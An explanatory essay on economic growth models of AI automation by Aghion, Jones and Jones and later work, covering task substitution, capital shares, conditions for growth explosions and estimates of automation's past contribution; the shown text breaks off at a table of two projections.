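# Aghion, Jones and Jones's models of artificial intelligence and economic growth

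## How can nearly every task be automated while growth stays steady?

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin F. Jones and Charles I. Jones, examines how AI could change economic growth and how income is split between workers and owners of capital. It grew out of the first conference on the economics of AI at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organisation, which issued it as a working paper. In 2019 it became a chapter of the book *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*. Aghion later shared a Nobel prize for work on innovation (Bryan, *A Nobel for Innovation*, 2025).

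Aghion, Jones and Jones treat AI as the newest stage of a process of automation at least 200 years old, which runs from the spinning jenny through steam, electricity and computer chips. Machines have taken over much human work since the Industrial Revolution, so a model of automation should fit the history of growth and incomes over that period before anyone uses it to look ahead. They ask what happens as AI takes over more of the production of goods and services, what changes when it also takes over research, and whether growth could then explode. They also discuss firms and competition, more loosely. Their stated goal was to help set a research agenda, and they made no forecast.

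### Basic concepts and the historical record

A production function is a formula for how much an economy produces from given amounts of its inputs, here capital (machines, buildings, software) and labour. The capital share is the part of national income that goes to the owners of capital, and the labour share is the rest.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to a second, the elasticity is the percentage by which firms raise their use of the first relative to the second. When the elasticity is above one, firms switch so much that the cheaper input's share of their spending rises. The share falls when the elasticity is below one and stays the same when it is exactly one.

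Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) puts US growth at roughly 2% a year for the past 150 years. The capital share was also fairly stable for most of the twentieth century, at about a third. Nicholas Kaldor listed both regularities in 1961, and growth theorists have wanted their models to reproduce them ever since. Economists use the term "balanced growth" for growth at a constant rate with constant capital and labour shares.

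### Zeira's model

The obvious way to model automation does not give balanced growth. In 1998 the economist Joseph Zeira described production as a set of tasks. People do each task until someone automates it, and from then on capital can do it instead. Output is the product of all the tasks, each raised to a power that reflects its importance, and the powers add up to one. Collecting the automated tasks together gives

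Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is the general level of technology. The exponent α (alpha) is the combined weight of the automated tasks. It is also the capital share, because the elasticity of substitution in this formula is exactly one.

If A grows at rate g and the economy invests a constant fraction of its output, output per worker grows in the long run at g/(1−α). The division by 1−α comes from capital accumulation. Better technology raises output, part of the extra output becomes new machines, and the new machines raise output again. The larger α is, the more the new machines add to output. With g at 1% a year, growth is 1.5% when α is one third, 2% when α is one half and 3% when α is two thirds.

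More automation means a higher α, so growth and the capital share should both have risen as tractors, assembly lines and computers spread. In the United States they did not rise in that way. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggested one explanation in 2016, which is that people may invent new tasks for labour about as fast as machines take over the old ones, keeping α constant. Aghion and colleagues looked for an explanation that holds even if no new tasks are added and machines end up doing almost all the existing ones.

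### Tasks as weak links

Aghion, Jones and Jones start from an observation William Baumol made in 1967. Sectors where productivity rises quickly, such as farming and manufacturing, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while slowly improving sectors, including many services, take a growing share of spending. This pattern, called Baumol's cost disease, arises only when people cannot easily replace the slow sector's output with the fast sector's, however cheap the latter becomes.

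To bring this into the task model, the authors kept Zeira's tasks and changed the way they combine. Output becomes

Y = A·(average of X^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

where X is the amount of each task and ρ (rho) sets the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1−ρ). Zeira's model corresponds to ρ = 0. The authors' main case is ρ below 0, which means an elasticity below one, and every task is then essential. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a simple way to see what that implies. Take a handful of tasks and imagine an infinite amount of every one except the last. Total output is then just the amount of the last task. Such a task is a weak link, or bottleneck.

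Capital does a fraction β (beta) of the tasks and labour does the rest. The authors assume that capital spreads evenly over its tasks and labour evenly over its own, so each automated task gets K/β of capital and each remaining task gets L/(1−β) of labour. The production function becomes

Y = A·[β·(K/β)^ρ + (1−β)·(L/(1−β))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

A rise in β therefore concentrates the same workers on fewer tasks, so each of those tasks gets more labour. It also spreads the same machines over more tasks, so each automated task gets less capital. Aghion, Jones and Jones show that when tasks are poor substitutes, automation works like an improvement in labour combined with a dilution of capital. This is surprising, as they note, because one would expect new machines to count as an improvement in capital.

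For example, if ρ = −1, which gives an elasticity of substitution of one half, and A and L both equal 1, the formula becomes Y = 1/(β²/K + (1−β)²). Because there is one unit of labour, the wage equals the part of output that does not go to capital.

| Share of tasks automated (β) | Capital (K) | Capital per automated task | Labour per remaining task | Output | Capital share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
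| 0.5 | 10 | 20 | 2 | 3.64 | 9% | 3.3 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 13.3 | 4 | 8.42 | 47% | 4.4 |
| 0.75 | 100 | 133 | 4 | 14.7 | 8% | 13.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 11.1 | 10 | 11.0 | 89% | 1.2 |

With half the tasks automated and 10 units of capital, capital is plentiful at 20 units per automated task, while labour is scarce at 2 units per remaining task. Raising the automated share, β, to 0.75 moves some of the plentiful capital into work that scarce labour had been doing. Output more than doubles, from 3.64 to 8.42, and the capital share rises from 9% to 47%. The wage still rises because workers receive a smaller share of a much larger output.

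If β stays at 0.75 and capital rises tenfold, to 100, output rises only to 14.7 and the capital share drops to 8%. This is Baumol's effect. Each automated task now produces ten times as much, but the price of its output relative to that of a labour task falls to a hundredth of what it was, so relative spending on it falls to a tenth. Labour performs a quarter of the tasks but receives almost all the income, because those tasks are the only ones whose output is still scarce. Without further automation, even infinite capital would not raise output above 16.

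The capital share therefore depends on whether automation, which raises it, outpaces capital accumulation, which lowers it. In the last row of the table, automation is far ahead, with β rising to 0.9 while capital stays at 10. Output increases slightly to 11.0, and the wage falls to 1.2, well below where it began.

### Automation at a constant pace

Aghion and colleagues' main simulation spans centuries and starts with no tasks automated in year 0. Each year after that, machines take over a constant fraction of the tasks that people still do, so the automated share approaches 100% but never reaches it. Growth settles at a steady rate. Capital's share of income starts at zero, rises gradually, and levels off at about one third. Workers therefore still receive about two thirds of national income in the long run, even as the fraction of tasks they do approaches zero.

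Growth can stay steady because automation keeps concentrating labour on fewer tasks, even after machines do 99% of tasks and capital has few left to spread across. With ρ = −1, each halving of the tasks left to people doubles the labour on each one and halves the number of tasks that hold back output, so together these effects multiply labour's effectiveness by four. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks a year, a halving takes about 69 years, and fourfold growth in 69 years is 2% a year. A fixed population therefore behaves like a workforce whose effectiveness rises 2% a year indefinitely. In standard growth theory, capital then accumulates until it and output both grow at 2% a year, and the shares of income going to capital and labour stop changing.

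In general, growth equals the fraction of remaining tasks automated each year, divided by one minus the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Automation therefore drives all growth in this economy, and growth stays steady only if the same fraction of the remaining tasks is automated each year. When tasks are harder to substitute for one another, the same pace of automation produces less growth.

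Individual sectors change even while overall growth stays steady. Suppose farming and the parts of manufacturing that machines had taken over by 1990 make up the first third of the tasks. Their output grows quickly, their prices fall, and their share of GDP declines every year. The automated part of the economy keeps its third of GDP only because more tasks are continually automated.

The long-run capital share depends on investment. In Aghion and colleagues' model, it equals the long-run ratio of capital to yearly output, raised to the power ρ. With ρ = −1, that is one divided by the ratio. If an economy invests 21% of its output, loses 5% of its capital to wear each year and grows at 2%, its capital settles at three years' worth of output, so the capital share is one third. If the pace of automation doubles to 2% of the remaining tasks a year, growth doubles to 4% and the capital share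 rises to 43%.

This result holds only if automation is slow enough. With investment of 21% and depreciation of 5%, capital cannot grow faster than 16% a year, even when machines produce practically everything. If machines take over more than 8% of the remaining tasks a year, effective labour grows faster than capital can, so capital becomes the scarce input and its share of income goes to one. Aghion, Jones and Jones mention this condition in a footnote and credit Restrepo with working it out. It deserves more prominence, since the fear about AI is that it will automate tasks quickly.

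Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, studied the same race between automation and capital accumulation in a closely related model. With an elasticity of one half and 1% of the remaining tasks automated each year, their simulated economy also grows at about 2%. Under their parameter values, capital can no longer keep up once the automation rate exceeds about 9% a year, far above the 1% in that simulation. Above 18%, wages stop growing and a unit of labour earns no more than a unit of capital. Between those rates, their proposition gives a long-run labour share of one, but it also has wages growing more slowly than output, which implies a share of zero. In their scenarios where AI can do every human task within 5 or 20 years, wages collapse.

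Neither of these papers explains why the pace would be constant or slow. Aghion and colleagues assumed it, and wrote that economists did not know enough about how automation happens to say whether it would outpace Baumol's effect. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) does try to explain the pace, with a model in which machines get better at tasks as data accumulate. In one case, the economy approaches full automation quickly enough to outweigh Baumol's effect, and the capital share goes to one even though tasks are poor substitutes.

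Steady growth also requires automation to be the only kind of technical progress. In the main simulation A never changes, so machines take over new tasks but do not get better at the old ones. Aghion, Jones and Jones concede that this is too extreme. If A grows too, growth is generally no longer balanced. In their second simulation, A grows at 2% a year and automation slows at exactly the rate that keeps the capital share constant, and the growth rate of GDP keeps rising. A third simulation alternates thirty years of automation with thirty years of none, which can produce periods of slow growth with a high capital share, rather like the United States in recent years.

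### Saving and the fit with past growth

In 2023 The Unjournal, which commissions and publishes evaluations of research, asked two economists, Seth Benzell and Philip Trammell, to evaluate the paper. Both evaluations appear with the authors' replies in The Unjournal's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*.

Benzell praised the model but objected to its assumption that the economy always invests the same fraction of its output. That fraction determines how fast capital accumulates, and so the outcome of the race between capital and automation. Benzell argued that neither of the usual theories of saving supports a constant rate. In models with overlapping generations, which Benzell has used himself, the young save out of their wages for retirement and the old spend what they have. If automation shifts income from wages to capital, it also shifts income from savers to spenders. Investment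 then falls, in some cases so far that later generations end up poorer than they would have been without the technology. A fixed saving rate rules out that outcome by assumption. Benzell's example from fiction is Isaac Asimov's *The Caves of Steel*, in which society has highly capable robots but stays poor because it reinvests so little.

The authors did not contest this. In their general reply to the two reports, in February 2023, they thanked both reviewers for "many excellent points" and added "we agree with them all".

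Korinek and Suh let households decide how much to save and still get growth of about 2% a year when automation is slow, so the steady path does not require a fixed saving rate. But their households plan for an endless future, so the model does not test Benzell's mechanism, which needs people who grow old and spend. That mechanism should be weaker on the balanced path, where wages remain about two thirds of income and grow with the economy. It would become a problem if automation were fast and the capital share climbed steeply, because the savers' share of income would shrink just as the economy needed more investment.

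Trammell was more enthusiastic, mainly about the model as an account of the past, and wrote that it "deserves a place in all but the most elementary introductions to growth theory". In 1961 Hirofumi Uzawa published a theorem showing, roughly, that growth can be balanced only if technical progress acts as if it made workers more effective. Taken literally, this would absurdly mean that people work ever faster beside machines that never change. The history is closer to the reverse, since machines became more capable while human bodies stayed much the same. Models that started from this more realistic picture, including Zeira's, had trouble producing steady growth. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, machines take over one task after another, and the result has exactly the form that Uzawa's theorem requires.

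Trammell also defended a feature that Aghion, Jones and Jones seemed to regard as a flaw. In the main simulation, the capital share rises for a long time before it levels off, which does not quite match Kaldor's constant shares. But Thomas Piketty and others have documented that the capital share did rise, along with the amount of capital per unit of output. In a conventional production function without tasks, that combination implies an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one, whereas much other evidence suggests a value below one. The task model is consistent with both findings, because automation can push the capital share up while the elasticity stays low. Trammell therefore disliked the simulation with alternating thirty-year periods. He thought it was ad hoc and gave up this success of the model to match the textbook facts more closely.

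Trammell added that if this is the best simple account of how automation has worked so far, it strongly supports the view that AI will bring more of the same for the foreseeable future. That argument depends on the account, which assumes that machines never improve at tasks they already do. The assumption looks historically wrong. Jones and Tonetti estimate that, task by task, the productivity of capital in the United States has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. Growth can still be balanced when machines improve, however. In a 2024 model by Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu, which Jones and Tonetti describe, automation raises the capital share and better machines lower it. These effects can offset each other while automation is still far from complete.

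## When would automating research make growth explode?

In the models so far, the general level of technology, A, either stays fixed or grows at a rate the modeller chooses. People find new technology through research, and machines already do parts of that work, such as sequencing genomes and solving equations. Aghion and colleagues therefore applied the task model to research as well. This adds a feedback loop in which better technology makes the economy richer, a richer economy builds more machines, and some of those machines do research that improves technology again. Growth explodes if the loop is strong enough.

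### Research as a set of tasks

An idea production function gives the amount of new technology that an economy finds each year, given its research inputs and existing technology. Aghion, Jones and Jones use

New technology per year = A^φ · F

where F combines the research tasks, some done by researchers and the rest by capital, in the same way as the earlier formula combined tasks in producing goods. The exponent φ (phi) measures how existing technology affects the finding of new ideas. If φ is 1, doubling A also doubles the yearly additions to it, so a constant research effort keeps technology growing at a constant rate. If φ is 0, the same effort adds the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage. Below 0, even the absolute additions shrink. For any φ below 1, steady growth requires an ever larger research effort.

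Suppose machines take over some research tasks and automation then stops. If research tasks are essential, capital accumulates until researchers are the scarce input. With ρ = −1, automating half the tasks then has the same long-run effect as quadrupling the number of researchers, just as it did for workers. If φ is −2, technology ends up 59% more advanced than it would have been, but its growth rate returns to its earlier level. Long-run growth would rise permanently if φ were 1, or if the elasticity of substitution between research tasks were exactly one, as in Zeira's model. With an elasticity above one, research does not need people, and capital accumulation can produce an explosion without further automation.

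If machines instead take over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks every year, technology grows in the long run at

(g_C + g_S)/(1−φ)

where g_S is the growth rate of the number of researchers, and g_C is the rate at which each researcher becomes more effective by concentrating on fewer tasks. With ρ = −1 and 1% of the remaining tasks automated each year, g_C is 2%, the same as for workers in the earlier example. If φ is −2, the formula divides this by three, so automation adds about 0.67 percentage points a year to growth. For comparison, 1% yearly growth in the number of researchers adds 0.33 points.

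A footnote in the chapter limits this result. The formula applies only if researchers stay scarce relative to machines. With the fixed number of researchers in this example, capital must therefore grow faster than 2% a year. But in this part of the chapter people make all goods without capital, so capital can grow only as fast as technology, at 0.67%. According to the chapter, the condition holds if φ is above 0. With φ at −2 it fails, and machines eventually become the scarce input. The 0.67 points then require something else, such as automation in the production of goods, to make capital grow faster. Otherwise, with a fixed population, growth fades away.

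In an evaluation for The Unjournal, Trammell also noted that Aghion, Jones and Jones assume a pace for the automation of research, although that automation presumably results from better technology. Trammell reported that growth can explode for some parameter values when a model includes this link, and thought it odd that the chapter left out the case that followed most directly from its set-up.

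### How fast ideas get harder to find

Economists estimate φ by comparing technological progress with the research effort behind it. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues did this for the United States from 1930 to 2015 in the working-paper version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. Total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth not explained by using more capital and labour, grew by about 1.5% a year. Research productivity, the growth obtained per unit of research effort, fell by 5.3% a year, halving about every 13 years. Dividing the rate of decline by the rate of progress gives an estimate of 1−φ. Their estimate is 3.4, which puts φ at about −2.4.

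The value of φ varies widely between fields. Computer chips improved by 35% a year while research productivity fell by 7%, so φ for chips is about 0.8. For corn, φ is about −3.5 or −6.2, depending on how research effort is measured.

More recent work uses similar numbers for the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti set φ to −2. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a value equivalent to −1.4, but also assumes that research effort rises only with the number of researchers to the power 3/4, because extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work. These choices have similar implications for an explosion, which depends on the exponent on the number of researchers divided by 1−φ. That ratio is 0.29 for Bloom and colleagues, 0.33 for Jones and Tonetti, and 0.31 for *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.

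In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, last revised September 2025), Trammell and Korinek also put the ratio at about one third. They warn that the historical data cannot separate its two parts. Slow progress despite many more researchers could mean that ideas are getting harder to find, or that each additional researcher adds little. It could also mean that the average researcher has become less able as the profession has grown. They discuss work by Ekerdt and Wu, who estimate a ratio of about three fifths after allowing for this last effect. The higher figure may suit AI better, since a laboratory could run many copies of its most capable system.

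### Explosions with one sector fully automated

Writers have used "technological singularity" to mean different things, and Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish two of them. In a Type I growth explosion, growth rates rise without limit but are finite at every date. In a Type II growth explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. They read Ray Kurzweil, who put the singularity at about 2045, as predicting Type I, and Vernor Vinge as predicting Type II.

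Infinite output is physically impossible. Trammell responds that exponential growth cannot continue forever either, yet economists still find it useful to know when a model produces it. The two types of growth explosion show under what conditions AI should speed up growth, and roughly by how much.

The paper then gives four examples. In the first, machines do every task in producing goods, so output is A·K. The growth rate of capital is then the share of output invested, times A, minus depreciation. At the earlier rates of 21% for investment and 5% for depreciation, if A starts at one third and grows by 1% a year, output grows by 3% a year at first. After 70 years A has doubled and growth is 10%, and after another 70 years it is 24%. This is a Type I explosion, and Trammell added that it does not depend on A growing exponentially. If a fixed number of human researchers improve technology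 ever more slowly, A still rises without limit, and so does the growth rate.

In the second example, machines do all the research and people make the goods. New technology per year is then K·A^φ. More technology raises output, and some of that output is invested in capital, so K roughly follows A. Aghion, Jones and Jones therefore explain the result with a single equation in which A replaces K, so that new technology per year is A^(1+φ) and the growth rate is A^φ. If φ is above 0, the growth rate rises with the level of technology, and A becomes infinite after 1/(φ × the initial growth rate) years. With φ at 0.5 and initial growth of 2% a year, that takes 100 years. Growth reaches 4% only after 50 years, 20% after 90 and 200% after 99. If φ is 0, growth stays at 2% forever, and if φ is below 0, it slows down.

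The economy-wide estimates of φ are all well below 0, so automating research alone would not produce this explosion. According to Trammell and Korinek, if the ratio is one third, automating research would raise the long-run growth rate of technology from a third of the population growth rate to half of it.

The transition could still be fast. They estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That stock has doubled about every ten months for six years. They also suggest that a burst of research could speed up the automation of everything else, in which case the acceleration might never end.

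Aghion and colleagues discuss the dependence on φ under the heading "search limits". They suggest that ideas may get harder to find because researchers must learn more before they reach the frontier of their field. An AI that can absorb far more knowledge than a person might escape that limit. But if ideas get harder to find because people found the easiest ones first, AI would also have only the harder ones left to find.

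Their fourth example applies the same equation to intelligence. An AI improves its own productivity at cognitive tasks, and if each improvement makes the next one sufficiently easier, its intelligence becomes infinite in finite time. Output need not become infinite too, because production also requires physical tasks, a point Aghion, Jones and Jones consider uncontroversial. But it does if the superintelligence can speed up research into physical tasks without limit, as the example assumes. Search limits could also apply to an AI's work on itself.

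### Partial automation and the feedback between capital and ideas

The third example is the most important for forecasting, because growth explodes in it before machines can do everything. The authors return to Zeira's way of combining tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of exactly one, and use it for both goods and research:

Output = A^σ · K^α · L^(1−α)

New technology per year = K^β · S^λ · A^φ

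Some symbols change meaning here. Machines do a share α of goods tasks, and β is now an exponent that represents their share of research tasks. The symbol σ (sigma) is the percentage by which 1% more technology directly raises output, not an elasticity of substitution. The exponent λ (lambda) measures the effect of adding researchers, but the number of researchers, S, and the number of workers, L, are constant.

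To see how strong the feedback is, suppose technology improves by 1%. Capital accumulation multiplies the gain as it did in Zeira's model, so output and capital both end up σ/(1−α)% higher. The additional capital then does research. Because ideas get harder to find, 1% more capital supports a level of technology only β/(1−φ)% higher at the same growth rate. Multiplying the two effects gives the strength of the loop:

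γ = [σ/(1−α)] · [β/(1−φ)]

If γ (gamma) is below one, each round of feedback is weaker than the last and growth does not explode. If γ is exactly one, the economy can grow at a steady rate without population growth. If γ is above one, each round is stronger than the last and output becomes infinite in finite time.

The table shows γ for several cases with σ = 1.

| Capital's exponent in goods (α) | Capital's exponent in research (β) | φ | γ |
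|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | −2 | 0.33 |
| 1/3 | 1 | −2 | 0.5 |
| 2/3 | 1 | −2 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 1/2 | −2 | 1.67 |

The first row is the chapter's own illustration, in which automating half of everything is enough for a singularity. It assumes a φ far above the estimates for the whole economy. With φ at −2, the same amount of automation gives a γ of only a third. Even if machines do all the research, γ at that φ passes one only when α exceeds two thirds. As in Zeira's model, α equals the capital share, which Jones and Tonetti put at 42% for US private business in 2023. With research fully automated, that share gives a γ of 0.57.

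Under the standard estimates, the threshold is 71% (Bloom and colleagues) or 69% (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*). With Ekerdt and Wu's ratio of three fifths, it drops to 40%, slightly below the capital share that Jones and Tonetti report. On Ekerdt and Wu's estimate, fully automating research would therefore be enough to make growth explode, without any further automation of goods production.

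All of this depends on an elasticity of exactly one. If the tasks in producing goods are essential, labour remains the limiting input until machines take over all of them. Automating research then has the same long-run effect as in the second example, and a Type II explosion again requires φ above 0. Elsewhere in the chapter, Aghion, Jones and Jones use an elasticity below one as their main case, so the third example departs from their preferred assumption.

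### The proof that failed

The condition that γ must exceed one is correct, but its proof in the 2019 book is wrong. Aghion, Jones and Jones considered the case in which technology grows faster than capital, multiplied the two growth rates, and used a chain of inequalities to derive a lower bound on the square of technology's growth rate. The last step, labelled "collecting terms", gives this bound as A raised to the power γ−1. If that were right, a γ above one would make growth accelerate fast enough for a singularity.

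The exponents in the preceding line add up to σ+α+β+φ−3. In the chapter's illustration with σ = 1, the power should therefore be −0.5, not 1 as published. A bound with a negative power falls towards zero as technology improves, so it cannot show that growth explodes.

Trammell found the mistake and supplied a correct proof. The copy on Charles Jones's website already corrected five errors, and Trammell found five more while writing the evaluation. None of them overturned a central conclusion, but Trammell noted that they make it harder to trust any result one has not checked.

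As Charles Jones (2026) recounts in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, Jones had long suspected that a cleaner proof existed and used the question to test AI models. In December 2025 ChatGPT 5.2 Pro produced one. It replaces capital and technology with two new variables, k = K^(1−α) and a = A^(1−φ). Leaving out depreciation and constant factors, the equations become

rate of change of k = a^n, with n = σ/(1−φ)

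rate of change of a = k^m, with m = β/(1−α)

Neither variable now directly affects its own rate of change, and m times n is γ. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that k^(m+1) eventually rises in proportion to a^(n+1), so the rate of change of a becomes proportional to a raised to the power m(n+1)/(m+1). As in the one-equation example, a becomes infinite at a finite date if this power is above one, which happens exactly when γ is above one. In the illustration, m is 1 and n is 2, so the power is 1.5. Depreciation does not prevent the explosion, because investment eventually outweighs it as technology improves.

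### Automating both goods and research

As α approaches one, the first part of γ grows without limit. So if machines do all the work in both goods and research, the model produces a Type II explosion however quickly ideas get harder to find. Trammell thought this "could have been the paper's headline result" and complained that the paper barely states it.

This is because machines can then build more machines without help from people. As long as they do so faster than machines wear out, capital grows at least exponentially, and so does research effort. Exponential growth in research effort is enough to keep technology growing even when φ is very low. Better technology raises the growth rate of capital, which raises the growth rate of research effort. Technology's growth rate ends up proportional to its level, so technology becomes infinite at a finite date, which a low φ delays but does not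 prevent.

This weakens the search-limits objection. Aghion and colleagues say search limits could be a bottleneck "even with complete automation", but their equation comes from the second example, where people still make the goods. Once machines make the goods too, a constant φ below 0 no longer prevents an explosion. Search limits would have to be harsher to prevent one. For example, if the stock of possible ideas is finite, φ must eventually fall without limit, and technology stops improving.

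Trammell and Korinek's review, published in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026, covers the combinations more systematically than the four examples do. They conclude most firmly that automating only the production of goods would raise growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions. Automating research alone might have only a moderate long-run effect. If both are automated, they expect a Type II explosion in most versions of the model used here.

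They also consider rival theories of research. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so progress may have a maximum rate that adding researchers can't raise. Full automation would then give only a Type I explosion. In theories that focus on incentives, innovators have less reason to invest if innovations replace one another too quickly for them to profit much from any one. In a model in the appendix to the 2019 chapter, machines do the first step of each innovation and people the second. Speeding up the first step lowers the return to the second, and in the extreme case people stop doing research and growth tapers off.

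Natural resources are only a small constraint on growth at first. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5%. If that share stays at 5%, α can reach 0.95, and with φ at −2 growth still explodes whenever β is above 0.15. If production requires these resources, their share will rise as everything else becomes abundant, and growth may eventually slow. Trammell and Korinek still expect a substantial period of accelerating growth before then, because the share would have to rise a long way first.

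## Would tasks that are hard to automate hold growth back?

When every task is essential, growth can explode only if people's share of the work falls to zero or keeps shrinking towards it. Aghion and colleagues gave several reasons why this might not happen, or might not be enough. Besides search limits, AI may never learn to do some tasks, other tasks may hardly improve even after machines take them over, and people may lose the incentive to do research if inventions displace one another too quickly.

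### Essential tasks and physical limits

To allow tasks to improve at different speeds, the chapter gives each one its own productivity, a:

Y = (average of (a·X)^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

Suppose a superintelligence makes output infinite in a share m of the tasks. Because ρ is negative, infinity to the power ρ is zero, so these tasks drop out of the average. They no longer hold total output back, but they can't add anything more to it. If ρ = −1 and each remaining task produces one unit, total output is 1/(1−m). That is 2 when half the tasks have infinite output, 10 when 90% do, and 100 when 99% do. Moving the freed workers to the remaining tasks would raise total output further, but it would still be finite.

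The remaining tasks could be ones that only people can do, or ones that machines do but that physics prevents from improving much. Aghion, Jones and Jones compare computing with power generation. In 1943 the Colossus computer performed about 500,000 operations a second, and by 2016 the fastest supercomputer was more than 10^11 times faster. Power plants became only modestly more efficient over the same period, and Carnot's theorem limits how much of their heat they can turn into work. Economic growth did not speed up despite the progress in computing, and may have slowed.

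This history shows that enormous improvement in a few tasks does little for growth. It is weaker evidence about AI, which might also widen the range of tasks that machines can do. Output can also keep growing without gains in efficiency if machines can build and run more power plants without human help, even if each plant is no better than the last. Aghion and colleagues accept that growth could accelerate in that case if the remaining tasks improve somewhat.

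### Faster displacement of inventions

In the two-step model from the chapter's appendix, machines find a new general technology and people then invent a product that uses it. The inventor earns monopoly profits until someone invents a product based on the next technology. If AI finds that technology sooner, the profits end sooner and fewer people do research.

The chapter's extreme case, in which human research and growth both stop, does not follow from its equations. An old product loses its market only when people finish inventing the next one. If nobody did research, the newest product would stay profitable forever, so research would be worth doing again. As the machines' step becomes instantaneous, the condition that determines the amount of research becomes the one in the standard innovation model at the start of the appendix, where people do research all the time. The milder objection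 that faster displacement reduces human research still holds, but growth can rise anyway because the economy spends less time waiting for the next technology.

The authors qualify this in two ways. If machines could also do the second step, growth could explode again. If speeding up the first step costs money, firms would stop paying for it as human research dwindled.

### Capital shares and robots

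The chapter also looks for signs of automation in the capital share. Since about 2000 the share has risen in many US industries, including farming, construction, chemicals, car making and retail. It was fairly stable in education, government and health. In transport equipment manufacturing, it rose in the United States, France, Germany and Spain but fell in Italy and the United Kingdom.

Industries that adopted more robots between 2004 and 2014 did not see systematically larger increases in their capital shares. Car makers bought more than 56% of new industrial robots in 2014, so the comparison depends heavily on one industry. Weaker unions and greater market power may also have raised capital shares. Even without these complications, this comparison would be a poor test, because in the task model automation raises the capital share while better machines lower it.

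### How much past growth came from automation?

Jones and Tonetti separate these two effects. In the March 2026 version of their study, capital and labour each have their own productivity at every task, and both can change over time. Firms use whichever is cheaper. When a machine takes over a task, it costs the same as the labour it replaces, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine improves faster than a worker would have. TFP growth is then

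baseline growth + capital share × (improvement of machines − improvement of labour)

where baseline growth is the improvement of labour plus any change in productivity that affects all tasks equally.

Jones and Tonetti took output, TFP and capital shares for US private business from 1950 to 2023 from official statistics. They also studied farming from 1950, and computers, motor vehicles, retail and software from 1987. There are no statistics on which tasks machines do, so they used Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches for and synthesises sources. For motor vehicles, they asked it to list 100 essential tasks that already existed in 1950 and that people could do in principle. They then asked what percentage of each task was automated every ten years from 1957 to 2017, and averaged the answers. For private business as a whole, their estimate of the automated share rises from 33% in 1950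 to 81% in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year.

They also assume that the tasks machines take over use, on average, at least as much labour as the other tasks people still do. They justify this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that work that is hard for people, such as long calculations, is often easy for machines, and vice versa. If automation goes first to the tasks at which people are least productive, it frees at least an average amount of labour each time. This lets them calculate a minimum for automation's contribution.

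In private business, the effectiveness of labour grew by 2.3% a year. In the steady-growth model, concentrating workers on fewer tasks raises this effectiveness by the automation rate divided by one minus the elasticity of substitution. Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity at 0.3, so automation accounts for at least 2.4% a year, which leaves baseline growth of at most −0.1%. All of TFP growth, 1.2% a year, must then come from machines improving faster than labour. Given an average capital share of 35%, the gap must be at least 3.6 percentage points a year. It is at least 3.2 points in every sector they studied.

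Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no more tasks. The output of the automated tasks would have become so cheap that the capital share would have fallen almost to zero, instead of reaching 42% in 2023. Further improvements in machines would have had almost no effect on total output. At least 87% of TFP growth since 1950 would have been lost, even on the generous assumption that people would have improved machines just as quickly without new uses for them.

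The choice of elasticity has some support. Studies of how easily capital replaces labour usually find values below one, and these should be upper limits for substitution between tasks. Computers provide more direct evidence, since their share of income in US private business has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% even though computing power has grown enormously. But the exact value matters. The loss from freezing automation is 57% with an elasticity of 0.1. With 0.5 it is 134%, so productivity would have fallen.

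ChatGPT's estimates matter even more. If the true automation rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap for private business shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the evidence that machines improved much faster than people almost disappears. In their January version, Jones and Tonetti called these estimates the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary, but repetition would not reveal an error that ChatGPT makes every time.

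The main estimates have also changed. In January the minimum gap was 5 points, and freezing automation eliminated nearly all TFP growth. In February, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of the authors' talk, put automation's contribution to past growth at around half. Charles Jones's Stanford web page lists a further version from May 2026. The conclusion that automation was important has survived these revisions so far, but the 87% figure is not settled.

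### What would automating all cognitive work do?

Before simulating the future, Jones and Tonetti calculate what infinite productivity in part of the economy would be worth today. If the affected tasks make up a share s of GDP and the elasticity is e, output is multiplied by

(1/(1−s))^(e/(1−e))

Software is about 2% of US GDP, so with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, infinitely productive software would raise output by only 0.9%. Cognitive work that people could do remotely on a computer might account for a third of GDP. Making all of it infinitely productive would raise output by a little under 20%.

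The calculation behind that second figure holds the output of all other tasks fixed, which in effect leaves the people who used to do the cognitive work idle. If they all moved into the remaining labour tasks and were equally productive there, the labour on those tasks would double, and the same kind of calculation gives a gain of about 48%. The true figure would probably lie in between for some time, because people cannot change occupations immediately. Even 48% is a small gain from infinite productivity in a third of the economy, so the weak-link argument holds, but the published figure overstates how much the remaining tasks limit growth.

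### Two projections

For the longer run, Jones and Tonetti add an idea production function, which creates a feedback loop between output and research. New ideas raise the productivity of machines faster than that of people, and better machines take over more tasks. They run the model at two speeds.

| | AI continues past patterns | Whole economy behaves like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
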